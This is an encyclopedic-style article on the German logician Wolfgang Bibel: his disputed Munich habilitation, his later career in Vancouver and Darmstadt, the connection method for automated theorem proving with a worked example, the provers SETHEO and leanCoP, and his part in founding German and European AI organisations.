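# Wolfgang Bibel: life and work of a German pioneer of automated deduction and AI

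## What path led Wolfgang Bibel from physics student to professor in Darmstadt?

Wolfgang Bibel, born in Nuremberg on 28 October 1938, is a German logician and computer scientist who took up artificial intelligence in Munich before 1970 and later held a chair in Darmstadt. His field is automated deduction, or automated theorem proving, in which a computer finds formal proofs that a conclusion follows from given assumptions. Researchers write the assumptions and the conclusion in predicate logic, the standard formal language for statements using "for all" and "there exists". Bibel's best-known result is the connection method, a compact way of searching for such proofs. The Deutsches Museum's *IGGI* project on the history of AI in West Germany places him with Gerd Veenker and Jörg Siekmann among the country's early theorem-proving researchers.

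German universities traditionally expected a future professor to hold the habilitation, a post-doctoral qualification based on a second thesis. Bibel submitted his thesis in Munich, but the faculty turned him down in 1977. He had to go to Canada to get a professorship of his own, at the age of 48.

The fullest account of those years is *Formierung eines Forschungsgebiets* (Bibel and Furbach, 2018), a history of the Munich research group by Bibel, who founded it, and Ulrich Furbach, who later led it. They disclaim historical objectivity. The critical introduction, by the historians Rudolf Seising and Frank Dittmann, is a better source on disputes that involved Bibel.

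### Physics, then logic

Bibel enrolled at Erlangen in 1958 to study mathematics and physics, with physics as his main subject. The first year was hard because his fellow students came from science-oriented schools and already knew much of the material. He passed the intermediate examination in 1961 and moved to Heidelberg in 1962. He then moved to the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich (LMU), where he switched to mathematics and took his diploma in 1964.

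He then returned to physics, working from 1964 to 1966 as an assistant to Werner Heisenberg at the Max Planck Institute for Physics and Astrophysics in Munich. Peter Mittelstaedt gave him a doctoral problem in scattering theory that turned out to have been solved long before. When Mittelstaedt left for a chair in Cologne, Bibel followed him but soon resigned. In an interview for TU Darmstadt's *Out of the niche, on to international fame* (2022), he called his younger self a "seeker".

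Mathematical logic suited him better. He completed his doctorate at LMU under Kurt Schütte in 1968, with a thesis on cut elimination in a part of type theory. A cut is a step in a formal proof that uses a lemma which does not appear in the final result, and cut elimination means rewriting the proof without such steps. The rewritten proof may be far longer, but a computer searching for a cut-free proof does not have to guess useful lemmas first, so the subject was decent preparation for his later work on automated deduction.

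On 1 May 1969 Bibel joined the Technical University of Munich (TU Munich) as a research assistant to Friedrich L. Bauer, one of the founders of German computer science. Bauer had divided his staff by topic, and the small group assigned to "mechanisation in mathematics" had no worked-out project. Bibel read the theorem-proving literature, met Veenker at a gathering on the Chiemsee that summer, and soon made automated deduction his speciality. In 1970 he ran a seminar on Raymond Smullyan's textbook on first-order logic, which Bibel and Furbach think was probably the first AI course at the university.

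Bibel spent the academic year 1970–71 as an assistant professor at Wayne State University in Detroit, where the computers were good, and programmed a theorem prover called PRV in SNOBOL4. Back in Munich, he had trouble keeping it running because TU Munich had no list-processing language and its technicians supported only Algol 60. He went to considerable effort to bring SNOBOL4 over from the United States himself, but soon got stuck for lack of support.

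Still, there was no open conflict in these years, and Klaus Samelson, Bibel's immediate superior and a close collaborator of Bauer's, let him run his own seminars and supervise students. By 1975 Bibel had overseen nine diploma theses, most on subjects close to his research. The university promoted him to senior assistant in January 1973, and he looked after the finances of an institute of about 200 people.

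### The habilitation dispute

In 1971 Bibel heard the computer scientist Robert Constable lecture in Ljubljana on constructive mathematics and automatic program writers. The lecture prompted him to apply theorem provers to writing programs. According to Bibel and Furbach, he also hoped to connect his own subject, which nobody else at the institute pursued, with the programming research his colleagues cared about.

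Bibel finished the resulting habilitation thesis, "Programmieren in der Sprache der Prädikatenlogik" (programming in the language of predicate logic), by the end of 1974. Its aim was to automate part of programming. A person states in predicate logic what a program should achieve, without saying how, and a theorem prover helps derive a procedure that achieves it. In papers of the late 1970s, Bibel developed this approach into a small set of general, logically sound transformations and tried them on problems such as finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network.

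Bauer's report, delivered in November 1976, was devastating. He argued that in an applied science such as computing one must seek the most efficient solution, or at least one more efficient than those already known, and that Bibel's scheme for automating programming violated this principle. He complained that Bibel had narrowed his outlook and pushed reality aside. He also found that Bibel had not proved all his claims to mathematical standards. "Instead of proving, the candidate tries to persuade," he wrote, in a passage Seising and Dittmann quote.

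Bauer was right that efficiency was a problem, but beating existing methods on efficiency is a lot to ask of a first attempt at automatic programming. Klaus Hörnig, a member of Bibel's group, programmed parts of the approach between 1979 and 1982, producing a feasibility study rather than a complete system. The complaint about missing proofs is more serious for a thesis before a mathematics faculty. Bibel and Furbach refer readers to Bibel's 2017 memoirs for the detailed reply, so their own volume does not settle whether Bauer was right on the particulars.

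Bibel collected further opinions from outside the faculty during the proceedings, and they were favourable. The writers included Bruno Buchberger, a mathematician in Linz, and Woody Bledsoe, an American pioneer of theorem proving. Both knew the field, whereas Bibel thought the referees chosen by the faculty's commission did not. However, he had sought these opinions himself, and the faculty was free to set them aside.

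The commission suggested that Bibel withdraw, as commissions usually did when a candidate was likely to fail. He refused, confident in his work and his growing reputation. By the time he saw that he might lose, the law no longer allowed him to withdraw. On 4 May 1977, the faculty council members who held the habilitation themselves decided not to continue the procedure. Seising and Dittmann report that nobody voted against that decision. Another reported tally is 31 votes against Bibel and three abstentions. In both versions, nobody voted for him. The dean wrote to him two weeks later but gave no substantive reasons.

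Bibel asked unsuccessfully to see the files, then sued, arguing that the referees' reports contained errors. In 1982 the court dismissed his complaints because the faculty had followed the correct procedure, without judging the quality of the thesis. Separately, in 1978, after a change in the law had opened a route from senior assistant to professor, he tried to become a professor that way. The attempt failed in 1980 on the ground that the university did not need his field.

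Bibel has blamed Bauer personally, describing him as a man attached to power and speaking of an attempt to liquidate Bibel academically. The AI researcher Wolfgang Wahlster also blames Bauer in *Laudatio auf Wolfgang Bibel zu seinem 80. Geburtstag* (Wahlster, 2018). He said that one Munich professor, unnamed but evidently Bauer, had treated his own style of programming as law and tried to suppress every other. Wahlster added that the professor telephoned him many years later, half apologising, to say that he now saw the elegance of a technique he had once called nonsense, and invited him to apply for the professor's vacant chair. Wahlster was speaking as a friend at a birthday celebration, which may have coloured his account.

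In the 2018 volume, Bibel and Furbach leave Bibel's own case to the memoirs and look for broader causes. They argue that German computer science had grown out of numerical mathematics and that its professors saw the computer as a very fast calculating machine. Few of them knew the work of Alan Turing and Alonzo Church on universal computation, without which the aims of AI were bound to look like fantasy. The structure of German universities also played a part. Bauer had up to 30 people working for his chair, and an assistant who fell out with such a powerful professor had no one else to go to for support. Bibel and Furbach also cite the strict line that the philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey had drawn between the humanities and the natural sciences. That seems the weakest part of the explanation, since the people who rejected Bibel were mathematicians.

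In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill published a very negative assessment of AI research, commissioned by Britain's Science Research Council. The report circulated in Munich, and Samelson used it as a blanket argument against Bibel's interests. This may help explain why Samelson, Bibel's superior, turned against him around 1975 after letting him teach and supervise for years.

Seising and Dittmann regard the case as typical of the period. Most West German computer science professors in the 1970s were dismissive of, if not hostile to, young colleagues who wanted to establish AI, and Siekmann remembered similar fights in Karlsruhe. But the two historians disagree with the sociologist Petra Ahrweiler. In a 1995 study, she treated the clash between old and young over theorem proving as a model case of Thomas Kuhn's theory of scientific revolutions, in which a new framework, or paradigm,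 displaces the old one. They object that AI found a place within computer science rather than displacing it.

The objection is strong, and another of their observations supports it. Early German researchers in language and image processing also counted as AI researchers, but they largely escaped such quarrels and often had the backing of their institute heads. Many of them worked in linguistics or came from physics and control engineering. Researchers in theorem proving, by contrast, were often employed by the very professors they were arguing with. The fight therefore seems to have been at least partly about who decided what counted as computer science within computer science institutes. Bibel and Furbach, who write of resistance "as with all scientific revolutions", are closer to Ahrweiler here than to the historians who introduce their book.

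Most of the surviving story comes through Bibel himself. The historians cite both Bauer's report and the dean's letter from his private archive, and they do not judge the thesis itself. Seising has also written that his research project on German AI history, which ran from 2019 to 2023, came about after he interviewed Bibel in 2018. These ties do not make the historians' quotations less exact.

### Visiting posts and a growing group

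The quarrel isolated Bibel at the institute well before the vote. From 1975 he no longer had a part in running the institute or access to advanced students, which kept his theorem-proving group from growing for years. His staff could not expect to earn doctorates there either, and Hörnig earned his at LMU.

The German Research Foundation (DFG), the main public funder of university research, took a more favourable view of Bibel's work. In January 1977, four months before the vote, it began funding a project on the use of proof methods in programming, the same subject as the thesis. After two extensions, the grant totalled about 640,000 marks. It does not answer Bauer's complaint about missing proofs, because a grant committee judges the promise of a plan, but it kept Bibel in research, with his own assistant.

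During the 1970s Bibel stood in for absent professors in Saarbrücken and Karlsruhe and taught at the armed forces' university in Munich. He was a guest professor in Rome in 1983 and a visiting associate professor at Duke University in North Carolina in the first half of 1985. In the winter of 1985–86 he temporarily filled a vacant chair in Darmstadt. Wahlster counts 26 unsuccessful applications by Bibel for a permanent post.

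Conditions in Munich began to change when a new university president, Wolfgang Wild, took office in 1981. In 1983 he brought in Eike Jessen, a computer scientist who owed nothing to Bauer. Japan's Fifth Generation computer programme had meanwhile frightened European governments into funding AI, and Bibel's group grew to 15 people, 13 of them scientists, entirely on outside money. The university housed the group in the back building of Augustenstraße 46, far from the institute, and gave it two telephone numbers. The minutes of a meeting in October 1986 record an offer from Siemens to hire the whole group at once, but the members saw no advantage in it for the moment.

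### Vancouver and Darmstadt

Bibel tried to find a chair near Munich so that he could keep the group, but failed. Meanwhile, Alan Mackworth, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver, had heard that Bibel might be willing to leave. In a birthday letter in TU Darmstadt's *Laudatio und Grußbotschaften*, Mackworth recalls that they first met in a bar around 1985 and that he could offer Bibel a professorship at UBC and a fellowship in the AI and robotics programme of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. Bibel accepted both and started on 1 July 1987.

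His staff met to discuss their future on 4 May 1987, ten years to the day after the faculty's vote. Bibel and Furbach reprint the minutes. The DFG grant was tied to Bibel personally, and several contracts were about to run out. Josef Schneeberger feared too much administration and doubted that the scientific level would hold. Georg Strobl did not share that doubt and was willing to do extra work to keep everyone together. The scientists all voted to stay with Jessen as one group, and Bertram Fronhöfer was elected their spokesman in a secret ballot, with eight of ten votes. The group lasted until 2007.

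Bibel had applied for the Darmstadt chair after his winter there and heard nothing for months. He told TU Darmstadt that the offer reached him when he had been in Vancouver for four weeks. He liked Canada, but his family had stayed in Germany. His good post in Vancouver let him bargain, and after long negotiations he got the staff and equipment he wanted. On 1 October 1988, a few weeks before his fiftieth birthday, he became professor of Intellectics, his own name for AI as a science. Three of the Munich staff came with him, along with Steffen Hölldobler from the armed forces' university. In Darmstadt they could take the doctorates and habilitations that the Munich institute had prevented his group from taking.

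He kept his ties to Vancouver as an adjunct professor at UBC, an honorary position he held until he retired. Seising and Dittmann date the appointment to 1989, but other accounts put it a year earlier, when he moved. He used the position to set up an exchange for strong students.

Darmstadt was difficult at first because computing was split between two departments that were often at odds, and nobody there worked on AI. Bibel built his group into the largest in the department, not counting the big research institutes attached to it. He also served as dean and introduced American-style interim examinations so that students learned earlier how they were doing. When Vienna offered him a chair in 1992, he used the offer to improve his position in Darmstadt and stayed. He retired in 2004.

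Bibel kept working after he retired. "I'm still working full-time," he told TU Darmstadt in 2022, at 83, from his home near Lake Constance. His page in dblp, a large computer-science bibliography, lists three items for 2024: a journal article on the structure of proofs with Christoph Wernhard, a paper of his own with a conjecture for theorem-proving research, and workshop proceedings edited with Jens Otten. The page, last updated in May 2025, had no entry for that year, and whether he has published since then is unconfirmed.

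## How does his connection method prove theorems, and what became of it?

Bibel described the connection method in detail in his 1982 textbook *Automated Theorem Proving*. A connection proof links opposite statements within a formula without changing the formula itself. If the links satisfy one condition, the formula is valid, meaning it is true whatever its symbols stand for. The method later helped Bibel win the Herbrand Award, the main prize in automated deduction.

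### Clauses, paths and connections

A literal is a simple statement such as P(a), which means "a has the property P", or its negation, ¬P(a). To prove that assumptions A imply a conclusion B, one first rewrites "A implies B" as "not A, or B". Further routine steps turn the whole formula into a list of groups joined by "or", where each group consists of literals joined by "and". Each group is called a clause, and the list is called the matrix. Many textbooks instead negate the formula and look for a contradiction, which swaps "and" with "or" but makes no real difference to the proof.

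A path through the matrix picks exactly one literal from every clause. A connection is a pair of literals with the same predicate, one negated, that become exact opposites once the prover has filled in their variables. Unification finds suitable values for those variables. It can match P(x) with P(a) by setting x = a, but it cannot match P(a) with P(f(f(a))), because they differ and contain no variables. The chosen values, together called a substitution, must work for all the connections in a proof at once.

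A matrix without variables is true exactly when every path contains a true literal. A path with both a literal and its negation, such as P(a) and ¬P(a), always contains a true literal. If a path has no such pair, all its literals can be false together, which makes the matrix false.

When a formula contains variables, a proof may need the same clause several times with different values. The prover can therefore make any number of copies of a clause, renaming the variables in each. The central theorem is that a formula is valid exactly when, for some number of copies of its clauses and some substitution, every path through the matrix contains a connection. Wernhard and Bibel (2023), in *Investigations into Proof Structures*, call a set of connections that covers every path "spanning".

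### A worked example

One example is to prove P(f(f(a))) from the assumptions P(a) and "for all x, P(x) implies P(f(x))". If P means "is a whole number", a is 0 and f means "add 1", the conclusion is that 2 is a whole number.

The matrix has three clauses: {¬P(a)}, {P(x), ¬P(f(x))} and {P(f(f(a)))}. The assumption P(a) is negated because it stood to the left of "implies".

With one copy of each clause there are two paths, and both contain ¬P(a) and P(f(f(a))), which do not match each other. The path through P(x) has a connection only if P(x) matches ¬P(a), so x must be a. The path through ¬P(f(x)) has a connection only if ¬P(f(x)) matches P(f(f(a))), so x must be f(a). The attempt fails because x cannot be both.

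Two copies of the middle clause are enough. They are {P(x₁), ¬P(f(x₁))} and {P(x₂), ¬P(f(x₂))}, with x₁ = a and x₂ = f(a). There are now four paths, all still containing ¬P(a) and P(f(f(a))):

| Literal from the first copy | Literal from the second copy | Connection on the path |
|---|---|---|
| P(x₁) | P(x₂) | ¬P(a) with P(x₁) |
| P(x₁) | ¬P(f(x₂)) | ¬P(a) with P(x₁) |
| ¬P(f(x₁)) | P(x₂) | ¬P(f(x₁)) with P(x₂) |
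| ¬P(f(x₁)) | ¬P(f(x₂)) | ¬P(f(x₂)) with P(f(f(a))) |

Three connections cover all four paths, so the formula is valid. The whole proof consists of the original formula, the number of copies, these connections and the two values.

The same pattern works for n applications of f. The proof then needs n copies of the middle clause, which produce 2ⁿ paths, but n + 1 connections cover them all. A path that avoided every connection could not take P(x₁), which is linked to ¬P(a), so it would have to take ¬P(f(x₁)). That would rule out P(x₂), and so on until the path reached the last negated literal, which is connected to the conclusion. Connection proofs are compact in the sense that they don't have to list the paths. When n = 20, the proof needs only 21 connections to cover 1,048,576 paths.

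### Resolution and matings

The main rival is resolution, which Alan Robinson introduced in 1965. A resolution prover takes two clauses with opposite literals and derives a new clause from their remaining literals. In the example, it derives P(f(a)) from P(a) and the rule, then P(f(f(a))), and then a contradiction with the negated conclusion. It takes three steps, the same as the number of connections, but it has to store the new formulas it derives, while the connection prover only adds links to the original formula. In *Comparison of Proof Methods* (Bibel, 2023), Bibel calls the extra formulas ballast that helps human readers but not the computation.

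Derived clauses can be useful, though, because they serve as lemmas, intermediate results that a prover can use repeatedly. A resolution prover can combine the rule with itself to get "P(x) implies P(f(f(x)))", combine that with itself to advance four places, and keep doubling. It can prove the case n = 1,024 in 12 steps, whereas the connection proof needs 1,024 copies of the rule and 1,025 connections. Most connection provers have no equivalent of these lemmas.

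Bibel accepts that this is a serious handicap for existing provers. He argues that it is not inherent in the method, because Elmar Eder's version can match resolution proofs with only a linear increase in length. He also points to the pigeonhole formulas, which express that n + 1 pigeons cannot fit into n holes if each hole holds only one. Armin Haken showed in 1985 that resolution proofs of these formulas grow exponentially, and Bibel published short connection proofs of them in 1990.

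The American logician Peter Andrews independently developed essentially the same method and published it in 1981 as theorem proving by "matings". Bibel writes that a connection and a mating pair are two names for one concept, and he traces the words to the researchers Robert Kowalski and Martin Davis. Färber (2023), in *A Curiously Effective Backtracking Strategy for Connection Tableaux*, slightly more cautiously calls the methods similar. Andrews and Bibel were still exchanging ideas in August 2023, when Andrews suggested by email that quantum computers might test many sets of connections at once.

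### SETHEO and leanCoP

The central theorem specifies what a programmer should look for but not how to find it. Bibel's Munich group built a fast prover, SETHEO, to carry out the search. Letz, Schumann and colleagues (1992) presented it in a paper with Bibel as fourth author. The name stands for "sequential theorem prover", according to Technische Universität München's *The Theorem Prover*.

SETHEO works backwards from the theorem. In the example, such a prover starts with P(f(f(a))) and connects it to ¬P(f(x₂)), which sets x₂ = f(a) and leaves P(f(a)) to prove. It connects that to a fresh copy of the rule, leaving P(a), and connects P(a) to the assumption. In harder problems several clauses may fit, and the prover has to back up and try another if its choice leads to a dead end. It could also follow one line of reasoning forever, so SETHEO searches a limited part of the possibilities first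 and raises the limit until it finds a proof. KU Leuven gives its speed as 70,000 inferences per second on a Sun workstation of the time.

leanCoP began as teaching material. In November 1999 Bibel was going out of town and asked his Darmstadt colleague Jens Otten to take a lecture on the connection method. As Otten (2023) recalls in *20 Years of leanCoP*, he wrote a small prover to show the students. The core of its first release was seven lines of the programming language Prolog, or 333 bytes.

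Otten and Bibel (2003) tested leanCoP on 2,200 problems from TPTP, the standard library for comparing theorem provers, with a limit of 300 seconds for each. leanCoP solved 750, proving 745 and correctly rejecting five. OTTER, a well-known resolution prover, solved 1,602. PTTP, another prover that works backwards from the goal, solved 999, and leanTAP, the small program whose style had inspired leanCoP, solved 137.

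Overall, leanCoP was well behind OTTER. More than half of its successes took less than a second. But it solved 60 problems that at least some leading provers of the day could not, including 39 that OTTER failed on. It was particularly good at planning problems, solving 25 against OTTER's five. It did badly where equality was the only relation, because it had no special technique for replacing equals with equals.

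Otten then added several refinements to make leanCoP 2.0. One stops the prover from looking for another proof of a literal it has already solved. This can make it miss a proof, but it often greatly reduces the search. He also found that small additions let the program handle intuitionistic logic, which requires constructive proofs, and modal logic, which deals with necessity and possibility.

Bibel applied the method to planning. A program proves that a desired situation follows from the present one and the available actions, then extracts the actions from the proof. Ordinary logic has trouble with this because its facts stay true forever, whereas actions can make facts false. For example, someone who spends a coin on coffee no longer has the coin. In the 1980s Bibel proposed that each literal in a planning proof should take part in at most one connection, so that an action uses up the facts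 it depends on. He had earlier tried to derive a procedure from a stated goal by theorem proving in his work on program synthesis, which was part of his rejected habilitation thesis.

### Competition and machine learning

Theorem provers compete every year at CASC, which ranks them mainly by how many problems they solve within a time limit. In 2007 leanCoP 2.0 proved 160 of the 300 problems in the main division. Vampire proved 270, but leanCoP proved four that Vampire did not, and its package was only 26 kilobytes, compared with 7,700 for Vampire.

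Vampire is a saturation prover, which means it keeps deriving new clauses, by resolution and related rules, until it reaches a contradiction or can derive no more. It won every category at CASC on 27 July 2026, for the second year in a row, according to *World Champions in Trustworthy Software & AI* (2026) by TU Wien Informatics, which helps develop Vampire. Rawson, Wernhard and colleagues, including Bibel, estimated in *Lemmas* (2023) that connection provers had been missing from the top group for about two decades. Otten, however, places leanCoP in the top three of the main division in 2009 and 2010, counting only provers that print out their proofs.

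*Lemmas* attributes the gap to the weakness seen in the doubling example, where connection provers do not reuse the proof of one subgoal for another. Bibel adds that they handle equality poorly, though it appears almost everywhere in mathematics. He also argues that thousands of researchers have worked on resolution and only a few dozen on connection provers, and that CASC reinforces this imbalance by rewarding whichever method is ahead. The shortage of researchers plausibly explains the trouble with equality, where he thinks known resolution techniques could carry over. It is a less convincing explanation for the lack of lemmas, since connection researchers noticed that problem early and have tried many remedies.

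Rawson, Eisenhofer and Kovács (2026), in *Constraint Learning for Non-Confluent Proof Search*, regard connection provers as still competitive on problems with many irrelevant axioms, which often arise when mathematicians call an automatic prover from inside a proof assistant. Their own prover, hopCoP, records why it got stuck and avoids getting stuck for the same reason again. On one puzzle, it needed 48,517 steps to rule out proofs of depth seven, while Färber's meanCoP needed about 6.4 million. With ten seconds per problem on TPTP, hopCoP proved 4,026 theorems and meanCoP 3,578. This gain is much smaller than on the puzzle, partly because hopCoP takes longer per step.

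The same choices that lead to dead ends have made connection provers popular for experiments with machine learning. At each step the prover has one partial proof and a list of permitted moves, as in a board game. A neural network can rank these moves. A badly trained network wastes time but cannot produce a false proof, because the prover allows only sound steps. A saturation prover would instead give the network an ever-growing collection of clauses. Otten dates the first of these learning provers, MaLeCoP, to 2011.

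In *Imitation Learning for Connection-Tableau Construction* (2026), Rømming, Bakšys and colleagues trained networks on proofs that a version of leanCoP had found. They replayed each proof, leaving out the failed attempts, and taught the network to predict the next move. They then ran the trained prover on the whole problem set and added any new proofs to the next round of training. With a limit of 1,000 steps per problem, the trained prover solved up to 46% more problems than leanCoP.

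That figure comes from leanCoP's weakest setting on M2k, a collection drawn from the Mizar library of formal mathematics, where the count rose from 474 to 694. With each prover at its best setting, the gain is about 26% on M2k and 13% on TPTP. Those are still good results, but the main limit was on steps rather than time, and the experiment did not include Vampire or any other saturation prover.

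### Proof structures and a conjecture

In his late work with Christoph Wernhard, a computer scientist in Potsdam, Bibel addressed the missing lemmas. They limited themselves to condensed detachment problems, which have a single rule that infers B from "A implies B" and A. A proof is then a tree with axioms at the tips and an application of the rule at each fork. If the same subtree occurs twice, it is a lemma and can be counted once. For example, D(1,1) stands for applying axiom 1 to itself. The proof D(D(1,D(1,1)),D(D(1,1),1)) has five forks, but only four are different because D(1,1) occurs twice.

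Their test case, a problem from the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, was to derive (a→b)→((b→c)→(a→c)) from the single axiom ((x→y)→z)→((z→x)→(u→x)). Łukasiewicz found a proof in 1936, and Carew Meredith shortened it slightly in the early 1960s. Modern provers often solve the problem, but with much longer proofs, and ordinary connection provers cannot solve it.

Wernhard and Bibel measured the size, height and reuse of every part of the two human proofs, looking for patterns that a program could copy. They built one such pattern into a prover, SGCD, which took a few seconds to find a proof shorter than any known before.

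In the lemma study with Michael Rawson and Zsolt Zombori, SGCD generated candidate lemmas, a machine-learning model selected the promising ones, and several provers received these as extra input. The lemmas greatly improved the performance of connection provers and also helped Vampire. SGCD itself solved LCL073-1, a problem about one of Meredith's axioms. The problem had held TPTP's highest difficulty rating since 1997, and only OTTER had solved it before, after the mathematician Larry Wos had done extensive preparation by hand.

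Bibel presents SGCD as evidence for the connection method. It partly supports the method, but SGCD also builds up lemmas from the axioms, as saturation provers do, so its success is due to the combination. Condensed detachment is also a narrow field, and Bibel calls extending the approach to predicate logic in general "an enormous research task".

In a four-page note, *A Conjecture for ATP Research* (Bibel, 2024), he proposed a simpler way to catch up with resolution. His example resembles the one above, except that the task is to prove both P(f(f(a))) and P(f(a)). The standard connection proof uses three copies of the rule, with x equal to a, f(a) and a again. Merging the two copies that have the same value, which Bibel calls factorisation, leaves two copies of the rule and reduces the connections from five to four.

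He conjectures that this kind of factorisation gives the connection method the same advantage that resolution gets from lemmas, and that proofs can be translated between the two methods with at most a linear increase in length. If he is right, connection provers could in principle close the gap while keeping their proofs compact.

Bibel gives little evidence for the conjecture. He notes that the shortest resolution proof of his example also takes four steps, and he cites a larger example in which merging cuts the number of copies from eight to four. Beyond that, he relies on long experience and leaves the proof to "younger and active researchers". The conjecture apparently remains open. Existing connection provers already reuse some solved subgoals, so the idea is less new than he suggests in the note.

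The doubling example seems to count against this, because resolution still needs only 12 steps even though each of the 1,024 copies has a different value of x and there is nothing to merge. But the clauses in those steps become very long, and most of resolution's advantage disappears if one counts symbols instead of steps. Bibel does not specify in his note which measure of length he means.

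## What did he build for AI research in Germany and Europe, and how was he honoured?

West Germany had no AI community around 1970. Its AI researchers were mostly young assistants at different universities, and those working on theorem proving, language and images knew little or nothing of one another. Ahrweiler calls them an "invisible college". According to Seising and Dittmann, Bibel recalled that no German professor worked on such questions. The Gesellschaft für Informatik (GI), the German computer science society, was founded in 1969 and at first had no place for AI.

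By the end of the 1980s, German AI researchers had a journal, an annual conference, a spring school, a European association and their own division within the GI. Bibel contributed to most of these, usually working with others, and did much of this work as an assistant without a professorship.

### Bonn and the newsletter

Gerd Veenker, a theorem-proving researcher whom Bibel had met on the Chiemsee, became a professor in Bonn in 1972. On 18 February 1975 he invited everyone interested in AI to an informal meeting there. In *On the Development of AI in Germany* (2020), Bibel guesses that Veenker had felt isolated among his computer science colleagues, particularly on a government advisory panel. Seising and Dittmann report that about 30 people attended. Bibel cites a range of 30 to 50 and regrets having no list of those present.

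Bibel and the historians date the organised history of German AI from the Bonn meeting because it led to a newsletter and regular further meetings. Hamburg had hosted similar gatherings earlier, including a conference on cognitive methods in April 1973 and, as Wahlster remembers, a meeting of linguists, psychologists and computer scientists in October 1974. Veenker called the Bonn meeting, and Bibel attended as a guest.

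Hans-Hellmut Nagel edited the first six issues of the newsletter, starting in May 1975. He was a physicist by training who held a chair of computer science in Hamburg, and one of the few German professors who openly regarded AI as serious research. Bibel took over in 1977 and edited eight issues in two years. By Wahlster's count, Peter Raulefs then edited four issues, and Wahlster, Peter Schefe and Harald Boley edited nine. The newsletter was free and went to about 400 people after a few years and 1,150 by 1984.

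In 1987 it became the journal *KI*, short for *Künstliche Intelligenz* (artificial intelligence). Seising and Dittmann write that Bibel made this change. That may give him too much credit, because his two years as editor had ended long before. Bibel himself mentions only "a series of intermediate stages".

### A place in the computer science society

The Bonn group, by then 51 people, met again in Dortmund on 7 October 1975, just before the GI's annual conference, and set up an AI group within the GI. Formally, it was a subcommittee of four, including Bibel, under a committee on the "digital processing of continuous signals". That topic was an odd fit for theorem proving, but Nagel chaired the committee, so the young researchers had a professor above them who wanted them there. The GI moved AI up to its highest organisational level in 1983, together with the foundations of computer science,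 and gave it its own division in 1989.

In these years Bibel contributed mainly by organising meetings. He ran a workshop on automated theorem proving in Munich in 1975. Then, with Raulefs and Joachim Laubsch, he organised the AI group's third meeting, its first to last several days. Siemens helped pay for the meeting, which took place near Bad Honnef from 7 to 11 March 1977. The 77 participants came from eight countries and heard 33 talks. Less than two months later, the Munich faculty ended Bibel's habilitation procedure.

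Seising and Dittmann regard Bad Honnef as the first of the German Workshops on Artificial Intelligence, whereas Bibel, more modestly, traces the annual conference back to Veenker's meeting in Bonn. In the same year Bibel and Nagel published a two-page report on West German AI research in the proceedings of the field's main international conference.

### Spring schools and a European association

German computer science degrees still included almost no AI in the early 1980s, so Bibel and Jörg Siekmann founded a spring school for students. The library catalogue VIAF lists a volume from the first school, held in Teisendorf, Bavaria, from 15 to 24 March 1982. The school was still running ten years later, when Bibel gave an anniversary lecture there. In 1985 he and the French computer scientist Philippe Jorrand started a European counterpart, the Advanced Course on AI.

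Of everything on this list, the European association seems to owe the most to Bibel personally. In the late 1970s he wrote to leading AI researchers across Europe proposing a joint body, according to a birthday letter from EurAI, as the association is now called. The replies were overwhelmingly favourable. In 1982 the European Conference on AI met in Orsay, near Paris, with 282 registered participants from 20 countries. It approved the statutes of the European Coordinating Committee for Artificial Intelligence (ECCAI) and elected Bibel as its first chair, a post he held until 1986.

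In the letter, EurAI's president Barry O'Sullivan states that the association would not exist without Bibel. This may be generous, since the letter marked Bibel's 80th birthday, and a continent with 282 people willing to attend a conference would probably have formed an association eventually. But the letter gives specifics of what Bibel did, and Seising and Dittmann also name him as the founder.

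During the 1980s Bibel often travelled to Eastern Bloc countries, including East Germany, partly as ECCAI's president. He found that researchers there worked on much the same subjects as in the West but got less done, which he blamed on state planning, repression and spying. They had not managed to build a community comparable to the West German one. Bibel says this is why the West German community could absorb them fairly easily after the Berlin Wall fell, as far as their political past allowed.

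Bibel's highest international office was president of the trustees of IJCAI, the organisation behind the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. He was a trustee from 1986 to 1992 and president from 1987, the year he moved to Vancouver, to 1989. The conference was held in Karlsruhe in 1983 with 1,500 participants, and Bibel thinks this made German computer scientists notice AI.

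### Money from the 1980s onwards

There is no good evidence that Bibel influenced Japan's Fifth Generation computer programme, as some short biographies claim. At least one of them cites EurAI's birthday letter as evidence, but the letter does not mention Japan. According to Bibel himself, the influence went the other way, because a 1981 conference in Tokyo on the programme made politicians in Germany and elsewhere pay attention to AI.

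Large sums followed, starting with the European research programme ESPRIT in 1983. In 1984 the West German research ministry provided several hundred million marks for information technology. In 1985 the DFG set up a collaborative research centre for AI and knowledge-based systems, with about 20 million marks. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) opened in 1988. Wahlster was its founding director, and Bibel claims no part in it.

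Bibel argues that German AI researchers could take full advantage of the money because they had been organising since 1975. This is plausible, though he did much of the organising and so has a stake in the explanation. The money also won over former opponents, or at least quietened them. One AI researcher remembered Gerhard Goos, a computer science professor in Karlsruhe, as a great "KI-Fresser", roughly a devourer of AI, but Goos sat on the DFKI's founding supervisory board from 1988 to 1991.

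After taking up his chair in Darmstadt, Bibel initiated a large project of his own, a DFG priority programme on deduction. In such a programme, research groups at different universities carry out separate projects on a common theme for several years. Bibel coordinated it from 1992 to 1998, according to EurAI's *Distinguished Service Award 2018*. TU Darmstadt puts the funding at 20 million marks and quotes him as calling the programme "a pretty rare prestige project" for the university at the time.

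That is about 30 times the DFG grant that had kept him in research in Munich, though this money was for groups around the country. It is also roughly what the DFG had given the 1985 centre for all of AI, which is a lot for one branch of the subject.

The programme funded work on the theory of deduction, provers and their uses. Its main published result is *Automated Deduction: A Basis for Applications* (1998), three volumes that Bibel edited with Peter Schmitt of Karlsruhe. The first covers logical methods, the second covers provers and how to build them, and the third covers applications in mathematics and in software and hardware design. Despite the programme, connection provers did not stay among the leading provers for long.

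### Students and CLAIRE

Bibel also trained people who later took leading roles in the field. He was first examiner for Gerhard Brewka's doctorate in Hamburg in 1989, and Brewka became president of ECCAI in 2008. Wahlster said in his birthday speech that Bibel had trained a significant share of the 126 AI professors then at German universities. This is probably an exaggeration, because three of the six professors he named as examples worked in the Netherlands, Australia and Austria. Bibel and Furbach count 13 later professors among the more than 60 people who belonged to the Munich group at some time, but the group continued for 20 years after Bibel left.

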